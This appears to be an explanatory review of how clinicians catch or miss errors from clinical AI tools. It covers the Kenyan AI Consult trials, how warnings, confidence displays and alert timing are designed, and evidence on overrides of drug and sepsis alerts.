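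That trial, the best evidence so far on patient outcomes, found better notes but no reduction in treatment failures. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't (2.0%). Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians gave an odds ratio of 0.77, which favors the tool, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no effect.

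### Warnings, explanations and confidence displays

The easiest remedy is to tell users that an AI system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. Participants pretended to be clinicians and classified tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented syndrome, according to whether each sample had more dark cells or more light ones. They classified 60 samples with help from a simulated AI system that made the same kind of error throughout, then 25 without help to show whether they had picked up the system's bias.

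In the first experiment, some of the 175 university students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others read that it was right 80% of the time, and others received no information about its error rate. Those who read that it was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions, and copied less of its bias afterwards, than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced the copying. The warning gave some protection in the third experiment, but people who had help from the AI still made more errors than an added group who worked without it.

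Changing the wording is simple, but these participants weren't clinicians. The task was also easy enough for them to do well without the AI, so its errors were noticeable. A warning may help a doctor less if she can't spot an error even when she looks for it.

A warning can also make users reject more correct recommendations. Vicente and Matute describe earlier work by Kim and Song in which any information about the AI's performance made people less likely to accept its recommendations, whether it was framed as accuracy or as error. The doctor in the earlier example made 39 wrong decisions by missing 20 of 50 errors and rejecting 19 correct recommendations. If a warning helped her miss only 10 errors but doubled her wrong rejections to 38, she would make 48 wrong decisions.

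The evidence is discouraging on whether explanations of a system's reasoning help doctors tell good advice from bad. In a randomised trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, clinicians diagnosed written cases with advice from AI models, some of which the researchers had systematically biased. *AI Consilium* reports that the biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though some of the explanations contained errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together.

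Citations can be more useful than other explanations because a doctor can check them against a source outside the model. In the dermatology study, CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where physicians judged that at least one citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. A supporting citation was therefore a good clue that CORA was right, and physicians used it. When they were wrong at first and CORA was right, they switched in 76.9% of cases with a supporting citation and 34% of cases without one.

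Clinicians missed errors when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. For example, the software may suggest a drug for a pregnant patient's rash and cite a guideline that recommends the drug for that rash, but not during pregnancy. A doctor who opens the guideline finds the drug there and is reassured, although the software did not account for the pregnancy. Checking that the source exists and mentions the drug takes seconds, but checking that it applies to this patient means redoing most of the original task.

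Confidence displays are meant to direct a clinician's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised trial of such an aid, with 72 AI-trained physicians and six written cases. According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, physicians see how accurate the model is in general, and then a coloured signal of how confident to be in its answer to each case. The trial cannot separate the effect of the general figure from that of the colours because it tested them together, although combining them makes sense for a product.

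How well such a display works depends on where the errors fall. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and marks 200 outputs as uncertain, including 60 of the errors. Without the display, a doctor catches half of all the errors, or 50. With it, she studies the marked outputs closely and catches 54 of the 60 errors there, but she checks the rest less carefully and catches only 8 of the other 40, down from 20 without the display. Her total rises from 50 to 62, but if the unmarked errors include the most dangerous ones, the display could still leave patients worse off.

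Before buying the software, a hospital can run it on past cases and count how many of its serious errors appear with a reassuring colour.

### What the results imply for the three views

Clinicians catch more errors than some critics of the override acknowledge. In Kenya they didn't act on 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations, which might otherwise have reached patients. But no study here found that clinicians came close to detecting errors reliably, and they did worst when the error looked well supported or matched a mistake of their own. The first view is therefore strongest for tasks in which clinicians can compare the output with their own information, such as examination findings, and weak for tasks in which they read the same text as the software and have little time.

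The second view fits the evidence best. Clinicians caught between about a third and two-thirds of the system's errors, which is a good reason to add other checks to the override. The findings also suggest that these checks should look for mistakes the clinician and the software share. An audit that samples only cases where the clinician disagreed with the software would miss those mistakes, and so would a second AI trained on similar data if it tends to make the same ones.

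The results for the third view are mixed. CORA and GPT-4 each performed better alone than physicians using them. In Kenya, too, the panel found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' first notes but harmful recommendations in only 7.8% of the model's responses. That comparison isn't fair, because the model worked from notes that a clinician had written after seeing the patient.

Omissions also complicate the case for using AI without a clinician. *First, do NOHARM* (Chen et al., 2025), a test of AI recommendations on medical consultations, found that failures to recommend something necessary accounted for most of the severe harm. If the system acted alone, the patient would have to notice these omissions. A clinician may not notice them either, because the screen doesn't show what is missing.

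### A trial that could decide between them

To answer more of this question, a trial would have to use real patients and the software's own errors, because no hospital could ethically plant dangerous advice. It would randomize clinicians rather than patients, as the Kenyan trial did, because a clinician can't forget what she learned from using the software on one patient when she treats the next. One group would work without AI, a second with AI, and a third with AI plus a warning or confidence display. For a low-risk task such as renewing prescriptions, the software could act alone in a fourth group, with a doctor standing by to stop anything dangerous.

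Experts who didn't know what the clinician had decided would then judge each output, using later test results. This would show what share of wrong outputs clinicians rejected and what share of right ones they kept. The researchers could weight each error by the harm it might do. They would also have to look for omissions and for mistakes that the clinician and the software shared.

The form should let clinicians do more than accept or reject a recommendation. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that clinicians often use part of a recommendation, or respond to it in ways that a simple score doesn't capture. A wrong diagnosis from the system may prompt a doctor to order a test that reveals the right one. An experiment that ends at the diagnosis counts this as a failure, even though the patient benefits.

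The size of such a trial would depend on how many errors it needed to include. Each group would need about 170 wrong outputs for the trial to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 65%. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, each group would need about 3,400 outputs in total, and more in practice because decisions by the same clinician resemble each other. A large hospital could run a trial of this size.

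Showing an effect on deaths or hospital admissions is much harder. Agweyu and colleagues report a calculation that detecting modest differences in such rare events would require more than 100,000 patients. Enrolling that many would take almost two and a half years at their trial's rate.

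## Should the system speak when called or on its own?

A clinical AI system can show its advice all the time, when the clinician asks for it, when a certain event occurs, or only when an estimated risk passes a threshold. Each option fails to prevent different errors.

| Design | Example | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| On request | A doctor presses a button for comments on her treatment plan | Mistakes she doesn't suspect, because she sees no reason to ask |
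| Always visible | A risk score stands beside every patient's name | Mistakes in patients whose score staff no longer look at, and wrong scores that sway everyone who reads them |
| Triggered by an event | A check runs whenever a doctor enters a diagnosis | Mistakes that are hard to reverse by then, or that depend on facts nobody has entered |
| Silent below a threshold | An alarm sounds when a heart tracing suggests a heart attack | Mistakes in patients whose estimated risk stays below the threshold |

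Suppose a clinician makes one decision for each of 1,000 patients, and 100 of the decisions are wrong. She has doubts about 40 of the wrong decisions and 100 of the right ones. A checking tool detects 70% of the wrong decisions it reviews and objects to 10% of the right ones. If she calls it only when in doubt, it finds 28 mistakes and raises 10 false objections. If it checks every decision unasked, it finds 70 mistakes but raises 90 false objections.

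The extra interruptions are a common complaint. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) that experts who receive predictions they didn't ask for often find them irrelevant or already know about the problem. Unrequested advice can also anchor a clinician's judgement, meaning she starts from the software's answer and doesn't move far enough from it.

Clinicians who call on a tool may still not use it to question their own thinking. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through written cases with a chat tool. Most looked up facts or sought confirmation with simple prompts, picked out one supporting detail and moved on. For example, a doctor might ask for the dose of an antibiotic without asking whether the patient has an infection. The clinicians engaged more deeply when the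 researchers gave the model the role of a specialist and had them write it a formal clinical note. Twelve participants are too few to show how common either behavior is.

### From a button to a background check in Kenya

Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic company, has tried both approaches with a tool called AI Consult. The first version, launched in February 2024, used the button described earlier. Clinicians also chose one of four prompts, such as a comprehensive review of the case, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o and colleagues, 2026).

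Clinicians used this version in about 60% of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). That is a lot for a voluntary tool, but it did not check the other 40%, which may well have included mistakes that nobody suspected.

Penda's own quality team audited 100 of the early cases and rated none of the advice unsafe. Agweyu and colleagues' outside panel later found potentially harmful advice in about 8% of consultations with the on-request tool. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 0.03%, so the team and the panel probably applied different standards.

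In January 2025 Penda moved the tool into the background. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field and moves to another, the record system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The fields include the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
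- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up. The clinician has to view and acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave her decision unchanged.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Running the check each time the clinician left a field gave the advice earlier. The advice still came too late when clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

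Penda also had to decide which problems deserved a red warning. It chose to give one when vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, were missing. Missing details in the patient's history initially triggered too many warnings. The model's requests for these details were often reasonable, but Penda relaxed the threshold and accepted some gaps in the history so that clinicians would keep paying attention to the warnings.

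An unrequested check might catch a problem that a clinician would otherwise miss. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh when she listened to an infant with her stethoscope. She said she would have missed it "on any other day" and credited the tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. This is one person's recollection, but she would have had little reason to call on the tool for a child she was ready to send home.

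### Fewer errors, and many red warnings left unresolved

Korom and colleagues studied the background version in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, it ran in a silent mode that stored the warnings without displaying them. Independent physicians, who didn't know which group a visit belonged to, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table compares the two groups from 1 March onward, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

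| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 14 |

These are large effects if the ratings are right, but the physicians judged the visits from the notes alone. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. The tool also encouraged clinicians to write more, so part of the drop in history-taking errors may have come from clinicians asking the same questions but writing fuller notes. Fuller notes are a less convincing explanation for the drop in treatment errors.

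Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last check of at least one part of the notes was still red. At the start the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings resolved hardly more of the problems than those who couldn't. Penda then had respected colleagues promote the tool, coached individual clinicians and showed them how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% in the other group.

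The reduction in treatment errors followed the same pattern, at 4.3% in the first month, with a confidence interval that included no effect, and 12.7% afterwards. Moving advice into the background was evidently not enough by itself. Penda was also fixing slow responses and unreliable displays during the first month, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effect of these fixes.

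The physicians found errors in 46.2% of diagnoses left in red, so the clinician may have been right to keep the diagnosis in more than half. One clinician complained that the tool gave red warnings about injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything. If managers rank staff by how few red warnings they leave, some may change a correct decision just to clear a warning.

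The physicians found errors in 20.5% of the diagnoses and 33.6% of the treatments that ended with a green tick. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. A green tick means only that the model raised no concern, and a clinician who reads it as approval will be less likely to find these errors.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Its employees co-wrote the paper with Penda's staff and a county health official. The raters did not know which group each note came from, which limits how far these interests could have affected the scores, but the results needed confirmation by more independent researchers.

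In the later trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts again gave better ratings to the treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool (odds ratio 1.71). But treatment failures didn't fall, and the trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic use for patients with fever or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. The trial added no incentives for following the advice. Running the check unasked seems to improve what clinicians write down, but nobody has yet shown that it makes patients healthier. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study, although two authors held stock options in Penda.

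### Reading first, AI second

In Penda's background design, the clinician enters her diagnosis before the tool comments on it. Pathologists and radiologists can work in the same order. The pathologist examines the whole slide and records a provisional finding before the software shows its markings. She then compares the markings with her finding and keeps or changes it. A radiologist would likewise examine a chest scan and record a provisional finding before seeing which spots the software had marked.

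An unaided first reading mainly helps radiologists catch findings that the software fails to mark. A radiologist who sees a marked spot first may study it closely and search the rest of the scan less carefully. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* warns that interfaces can cause automation bias if they show suggestions too early, and recommends an independent first read. The recommendation does not include figures for how much accuracy this preserves or how much time it takes.

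The 27 radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw the software's ratings from the start, so the experiment can't show whether reading the mammograms first would have protected them from the wrong ratings.

Recent evidence on whether physicians should form their own judgement before seeing the system's advice comes from diagnostic cases rather than images. It doesn't clearly favour judging first, since physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues improved with either order. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the dermatology physicians all answered first, yet wrong advice still misled some of them, and others ignored correct advice. Sivaraman and colleagues also note that a second opinion may not influence an expert who has already made up her mind.

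Reading first also gives up much of the time the software could save. Suppose a radiologist reads 40 scans a day and needs five minutes for each without software, four if the markings are there from the start, and six if she reads first and then compares. Reading first would take her 80 minutes a day longer than starting with the markings. A department might accept the extra time when searching for cancer, where a missed spot can be fatal. Reading first makes less sense for counting stained cells, since the pathologist can check the software's count against the slide without producing her own.

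Even a first reading may not be fully independent. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* also describes software that moves likely cancers to the top of the pathologist's list. A pathologist who knows this has a hint before she opens the slide. Laboratories that use both features could mix some routine cases into the top of the list.

### Advice or alarm in the emergency department

Emergency doctors have less time for a first reading. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies published between 2015 and early 2025. It distinguishes advisory designs, which present probabilities, ranked options or background information, from alert-driven designs, which are meant to trigger immediate action.

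Systems that alert doctors on their own can speed up care, but they raised concerns about alert fatigue and whether doctors would trust them in the long run. The most persuasive example of faster care is a system that detects heart attacks and alerts physicians on their phones. The time from a patient's arrival to the reopening of the blocked artery fell from 69 to 61 minutes. Another alert, which appeared when a doctor ordered a scan that seemed inappropriate, took an average of 24 seconds to deal with and changed the doctor's choice in only 0.1% of all imaging orders.

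These two results probably differ because the alerts called for different responses. A heart attack has an urgent and fairly standard response, so a doctor who trusts the alarm knows what to do next. The imaging alert contradicted a decision the doctor had just made, perhaps for reasons that weren't in the record. Hospitals can also show information without interrupting doctors. One health system put its predictions of how COVID-19 patients would fare on the screen where doctors decided on admission, so the predictions were available at the right moment without a pop-up.

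Saleem and colleagues don't say which approach is best, and recommend balancing speed, reliability and how easily doctors can interpret the output. Their evidence wouldn't support a stronger conclusion. They didn't grade the quality of the studies, and only three of the 18 studies that described implementation had reached full live operation. They also describe one triage tool both as well integrated with the record and as requiring staff to look outside their normal workflow. None of the studies tested a generative language model, so the review provides little evidence about tools like AI Consult.

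An alarm is easiest to justify when minutes matter and most patients need the same response. For slower decisions with several reasonable answers, advice will usually do less harm if it appears after the doctor has written down her own plan.

### What to settle in writing beforehand

A hospital should document when and how staff may use the system before anyone depends on it. For a background check on prescriptions in an outpatient clinic, the entries might look like this:

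| Question | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who may call the system or receive its output? | Doctors and prescribing nurses, through their own logins |
| For which patients? | Adults attending in person |
| When must staff not use it? | When a patient needs emergency treatment, when she is pregnant (until the hospital has tested the system for this), or when nobody has entered her current medicines |
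| How can users see its state? | "Checked" with the time, "checking", "off" or "failed" |
| What do staff do when it is off? | A pharmacist reviews high-risk prescriptions |

The hospital also has to check that the software follows the document. In the later Kenyan trial, only clinicians in the AI group were supposed to have access through their logins, but a configuration error switched the tool on for some of the others, causing 45 recorded violations.

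Restrictions on use should be based on known weaknesses. The example above excludes pregnant patients because Korom and colleagues describe a woman in her first trimester who received an unsuitable drug, and the tool didn't suggest a safer one. Clinicians at Penda had also asked for its pregnancy guidance to be updated. The hospital can change the entry once it has tested a new version on such cases.

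Users need to know whether a silent system is working or has failed. Before Penda added the green tick, an empty screen could mean that the tool had no concerns or that a warning was still loading, so clinicians waited. The tick solved this as long as the rest of the display worked. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool generated several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Nobody could establish whether the clinician saw them, because the system wasn't yet recording acknowledgements and didn't display red alerts reliably.

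A tick with no time on it can also stay on the screen after the connection has dropped. To catch this, the hospital could send the system an invented patient's record with an obvious danger every hour and check that a red warning appears on a clinic computer. If it doesn't, staff should get a message that the check has failed and switch to the fallback.

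## How hard should it be to dismiss the system's advice?

At Penda, a clinician could get past a red warning by acknowledging it, without changing her decision or explaining it. A hospital could make such a warning easier or much harder to dismiss. If one click is enough, a tired clinician may close a warning that would have saved a patient, but if she has to call someone first, she may follow bad advice because that is quicker than refusing it.

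Making alerts harder to dismiss usually changes how staff respond to both true and false ones. The sepsis alert described earlier fires for 40 patients with sepsis and 95 without. Suppose staff act on 28 of the true alerts and 7 of the false ones when they can close an alert with one click, but on 34 true alerts and 25 false ones when they must give a written reason. With the written reason required, six more patients with sepsis get prompt treatment, but 18 more patients without it get tests or antibiotics they don't need. The requirement helps patients overall if treating one case of sepsis promptly does more than three times as much good as a needless response does harm.

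### From one click to a hard stop

| Design | What a doctor does to prescribe a drug despite a warning | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-click dismissal | She closes the warning | She closes it from habit, without reading it |
| Required reason | She picks a reason from a list or types one | She picks whatever is at the top of the list |
| Second person's approval | She rings a pharmacist, who can release the order | Nobody answers, or the pharmacist agrees without checking |
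| Hard stop | She can't place the order until she removes the conflict, for example by stopping another drug | A patient who needs both drugs goes without one |

Researchers define "soft stop" and "hard stop" differently. The review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* says users can usually pass a soft stop by acknowledging it. A hard stop blocks the order, though some can be overridden after a call to a pharmacist or specialist. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an alert is a hard stop if the prescriber must respond to it before going on, so an alert that requires a reason would count. Two studies of "hard stops" may therefore have tested very different alerts.

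*SimClinician* (2025), which describes a simulation for testing how psychologists work with AI, treats confirmation clicks and brief justifications as a middle ground. It cites deployments in which asking for a justification reduced inappropriate prescribing, and it warns that hard stops often lead to unsafe workarounds. For example, a doctor who can't order a drug on the computer might ask a nurse to fetch it from the cupboard, so no software checks the dose.

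A hospital can also influence a decision without showing the doctor an alert to dismiss. The North Carolina study describes prescription forms that open with a few days' supply of opioids already filled in. A doctor who wants a different amount changes the number.

### What doctors do with drug alerts

Prescribing software has warned doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses for decades, so researchers know more about dismissal in prescribing than anywhere else in medicine. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules rather than machine learning. The systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) gives almost the same range, 46% to 96%, from more recent reviews. Studies usually count an override whenever the order stays unchanged,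 so these figures include both alerts that nobody read and alerts that a doctor considered and rejected.

A common explanation for these rates is alert fatigue. Awad, Loveday and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Human Factors–Based Guideline*, describe how excessive and inappropriate alerts desensitise users until they override the relevant ones too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* adds that repeated false alerts can make overriding habitual. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study that compared nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift with nurses who received fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts overrode more of them and reported a greater loss of vigilance. However, the loss of vigilance was self-reported, and busier wards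 may produce both more alerts and more tired nurses.

Fatigue can't explain every override, however. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may override an alert because it repeats an earlier one or because she knows of an exception. Researchers have gone back to patients' records to judge whether doctors were right to override alerts.

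The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises a study in which Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts. They judged 53% of the overrides appropriate on average, but the share ranged from 12% for advice about kidney function to 92% for allergies. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73% of the alerts for allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate.

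Allergy alerts often fire because the record still lists an allergy to a drug that the patient has since taken safely. Kidney alerts warn that the patient's body may clear a drug too slowly, which a doctor can't tell by looking. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 kidney alerts (78%). Reviewers checked 289 of these overrides and judged only 85 (29%) appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped or fluctuated temporarily. Forty of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half the alerts and overrode 90.5% of those. Talking to those 40 might help more than redesigning the alert for everyone.

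Even when most overrides are appropriate, the rest can put many patients at risk. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 68% of 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care to be appropriate. The other 158 included overrides of alerts about drug combinations that could cause heart damage or a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often, so it may not represent their colleagues. In an intensive care study, reviewers judged about four in five overrides appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug.

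Differences in override rates between departments can also mislead. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors in family and internal medicine overrode 52% of their alerts, while emergency doctors overrode 4%. This gap may reflect patients' histories rather than carelessness among family doctors. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and only about 4% for those who hadn't (37 of 949), and family doctors probably see more patients who have used these drugs for years. Earlier use is a sensible reason to be less worried, though it doesn't prove that the drug is safe for that patient in the long run.

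Some alerts are so badly designed that dismissing them is nearly always right. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to check a new patient's home medicines that fired if the doctor opened the medication list before the pharmacists had finished their part. A similar prompt fired when an outpatient doctor happened to open the record. Making these alerts harder to dismiss would waste staff time without protecting anyone.

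### A near-hard stop that ended early

In 2010 Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of an alert that was hard to dismiss. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) explains how it worked. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

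At two hospitals in the University of Pennsylvania's health system, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. In the alert group, a window blocked the order when a clinician tried to combine the drugs. The clinician could still place the order by calling the pharmacy, or by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was already normal practice.

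The alert changed prescribing a great deal. After 57% of the 194 alerts, the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the comparison group when the alert would have appeared.

But four patients in the alert group had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't receive it to prevent infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers checked the records and found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board still stopped the trial early. The board had earlier questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from half the clinicians, because it was so sure the alert would work.

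The alert had affected 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay or a missed treatment. Strom and Schinnar don't know how many bleeds the alert prevented or whether its benefits outweighed the harm. The trial is strong evidence that blocking an order changes what doctors prescribe, but much weaker evidence on whether patients are better off.

The response to blocking was best in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end. The ten-minute limit may also overstate the alert's effect, since a doctor who reordered the drug an hour later counted as having heeded it. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who accepted an alert prescribed the same drug again afterwards, so it counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

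A hard stop makes most sense when the order is almost never right and waiting does little harm. No patient needs the cancer drug vincristine injected into the fluid around the spine, where it is usually fatal, so a hospital can safely block that order. Few machine learning predictions are as certain. If the sepsis alert blocked all other orders until someone started antibiotics, it would obstruct the care of 95 patients without sepsis to reach 40 with it.

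Where a hospital needs a strong barrier, it could let a doctor release an urgent drug at once and have a pharmacist review the order within the hour. That might have prevented at least some of the four delays. For less dangerous cases, Awad and colleagues recommend designs that make the right choice easier without interrupting anyone. They would reserve interruptions for high-risk situations that need immediate action. There is less evidence for designs that don't interrupt; *The Effect of Computerized Alerts* found randomised trials only of alerts that interrupt.

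### Sepsis alerts that staff ignore or mute

Machine learning hasn't removed the problem. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, in 2023 staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic health records company Epic.

Alert fatigue, workload and the model itself were all partly responsible. The model's reported success rate of 87% fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model did best when clinicians already suspected sepsis. A nurse who ignores an alert about a patient already on antibiotics may do no harm, but she also learns not to expect the next alert to be useful.

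The article contrasts this model with TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins whose developers worked with nurses and intensive care doctors from the start. A trial at several sites linked TREWS to fewer deaths from sepsis. The two systems also differ in their training data and in how they define sepsis, so the contrast can't show how much involving clinicians contributed.

Many hospitals let staff mute alerts for a few hours, much like the temporary interventions Herrmann suggests. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that most alerts came soon after admission. In theory, silencing further alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce their number, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

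Muting may also hide the most important alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled muting with data from one regional health system. With muting, the model scored 0.53 on a measure of how often it ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, where chance would score 0.5.

Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alerts first. Suppose a nurse mutes an alert for eight hours at 8 a.m. because the patient is well, and he develops sepsis at noon. She gets no warning until 4 p.m. The model might have done better if the researchers had adjusted it to local patients, and nurses may notice a deteriorating patient without any alert. Still, a mute that ends early when the score rises sharply would be safer than one with a fixed length.

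Software can also learn which alerts to suppress. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* reports that systems trained on each prescriber's past responses have proved feasible at single sites. However, these systems learn from bad overrides as well as good ones. The doctors who overrode nine in ten kidney alerts would probably stop seeing those alerts, although most of the kidney overrides that reviewers checked were wrong.

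### Two wards with the same override rate

Suppose two wards each receive the 135 sepsis alerts from the earlier example, and staff on each ward dismiss 100 of them.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts that staff acted on | 28 | 5 |
| True alerts that staff dismissed | 12 | 35 |
| False alerts that staff acted on | 7 | 30 |
| False alerts that staff dismissed | 88 | 65 |
| Override rate | 74% | 74% |
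| Share of dismissals that were right | 88% | 65% |

Ward A acts on 28 of its 40 true alerts and Ward B on five, but a manager who saw only the override rates would think the wards equally safe.

Ward B's 65% is worse than chance, even though it is higher than the average of 53% that Nanji and colleagues found. Of the 135 alerts, 95 are false, so staff who closed 100 at random would be right about 70 times. Staff could do worse than chance if they respond to a patient's first alert, soon after admission, and then dismiss later ones as repeats.

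The same arithmetic applies to the medication studies. If nearly all allergy alerts are false, a doctor who overrides every one without reading it will still be right most of the time. The gap between 92% for allergies and 12% for kidney function may therefore be due more to the alerts than to the doctors. To find out how well doctors choose, reviewers also have to check the alerts that doctors accepted, as *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* did.

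A hospital can review a sample of dismissals instead of all of them. A reviewer who checked 30 from each ward against the patients' later diagnoses would expect to find about four wrong ones in Ward A and ten or eleven in Ward B. The reviewer should also note whether the patient was already receiving treatment when the alert fired, because dismissing a true alert may then have made no difference. *Hospital Digital Transformation* recommends tracking response times, reasons for dismissal and later harm as well, instead of relying on a single override rate.

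Targets for the override rate are risky for the same reason. If the hospital told both wards to cut their rate to 60%, each would have to act on at least 19 more alerts. Only 12 of Ward A's dismissed alerts were true, so at least seven of those extra responses would go to patients without sepsis.

### Asking for a reason

Requiring a reason for an override makes the clinician pause, and it may also help the hospital repair the alert. At one hospital, reviewers checked overrides that clinicians had explained as "inaccurate warning". For allergy alerts, 40 of 48 overrides were appropriate, usually because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. For drug interaction alerts, none of the 15 overrides were appropriate. The reason was therefore good evidence that an allergy alert needed fixing, but for interaction alerts it was mostly a sign that the clinician was mistaken.

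A doctor who dismisses 50 alerts a day and spends 15 seconds giving a reason for each loses about 12 minutes a day. She is also likely to start choosing the quickest answer, such as "not clinically relevant", and a list full of that answer isn't useful.

Clinicians don't always abuse an easy override, though. In the Pennsylvania trial, anyone could have bypassed the alert by claiming that the patient needed protection against pneumonia, which was much easier than ringing the pharmacy, but the researchers recorded only seven such overrides. Clinicians may have been more careful because the claim was specific and easy to check against the patient's record.

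The hospital could ask for a reason whenever dismissing an alert might lead to serious harm, and offer answers that fit the alert. For sepsis these might include "already treating" and "examined, another cause more likely". For minor alerts it could ask after a random one in ten dismissals. That would collect enough reasons to show which alerts need repair and take a tenth as much staff time as asking every time, but it wouldn't make anyone pause over the other nine.

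Clinicians also worry about who will read their answers. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 American physicians a mock-up screen from an imaginary AI tool that recommends drugs and doses, and interviewed them about it. These physicians already have to click to confirm that they have reviewed the most serious drug warnings required by the FDA. The record system stores the click, and they understand it as accepting medical and legal responsibility. They didn't know whether a click on the AI's advice would count in the same way.

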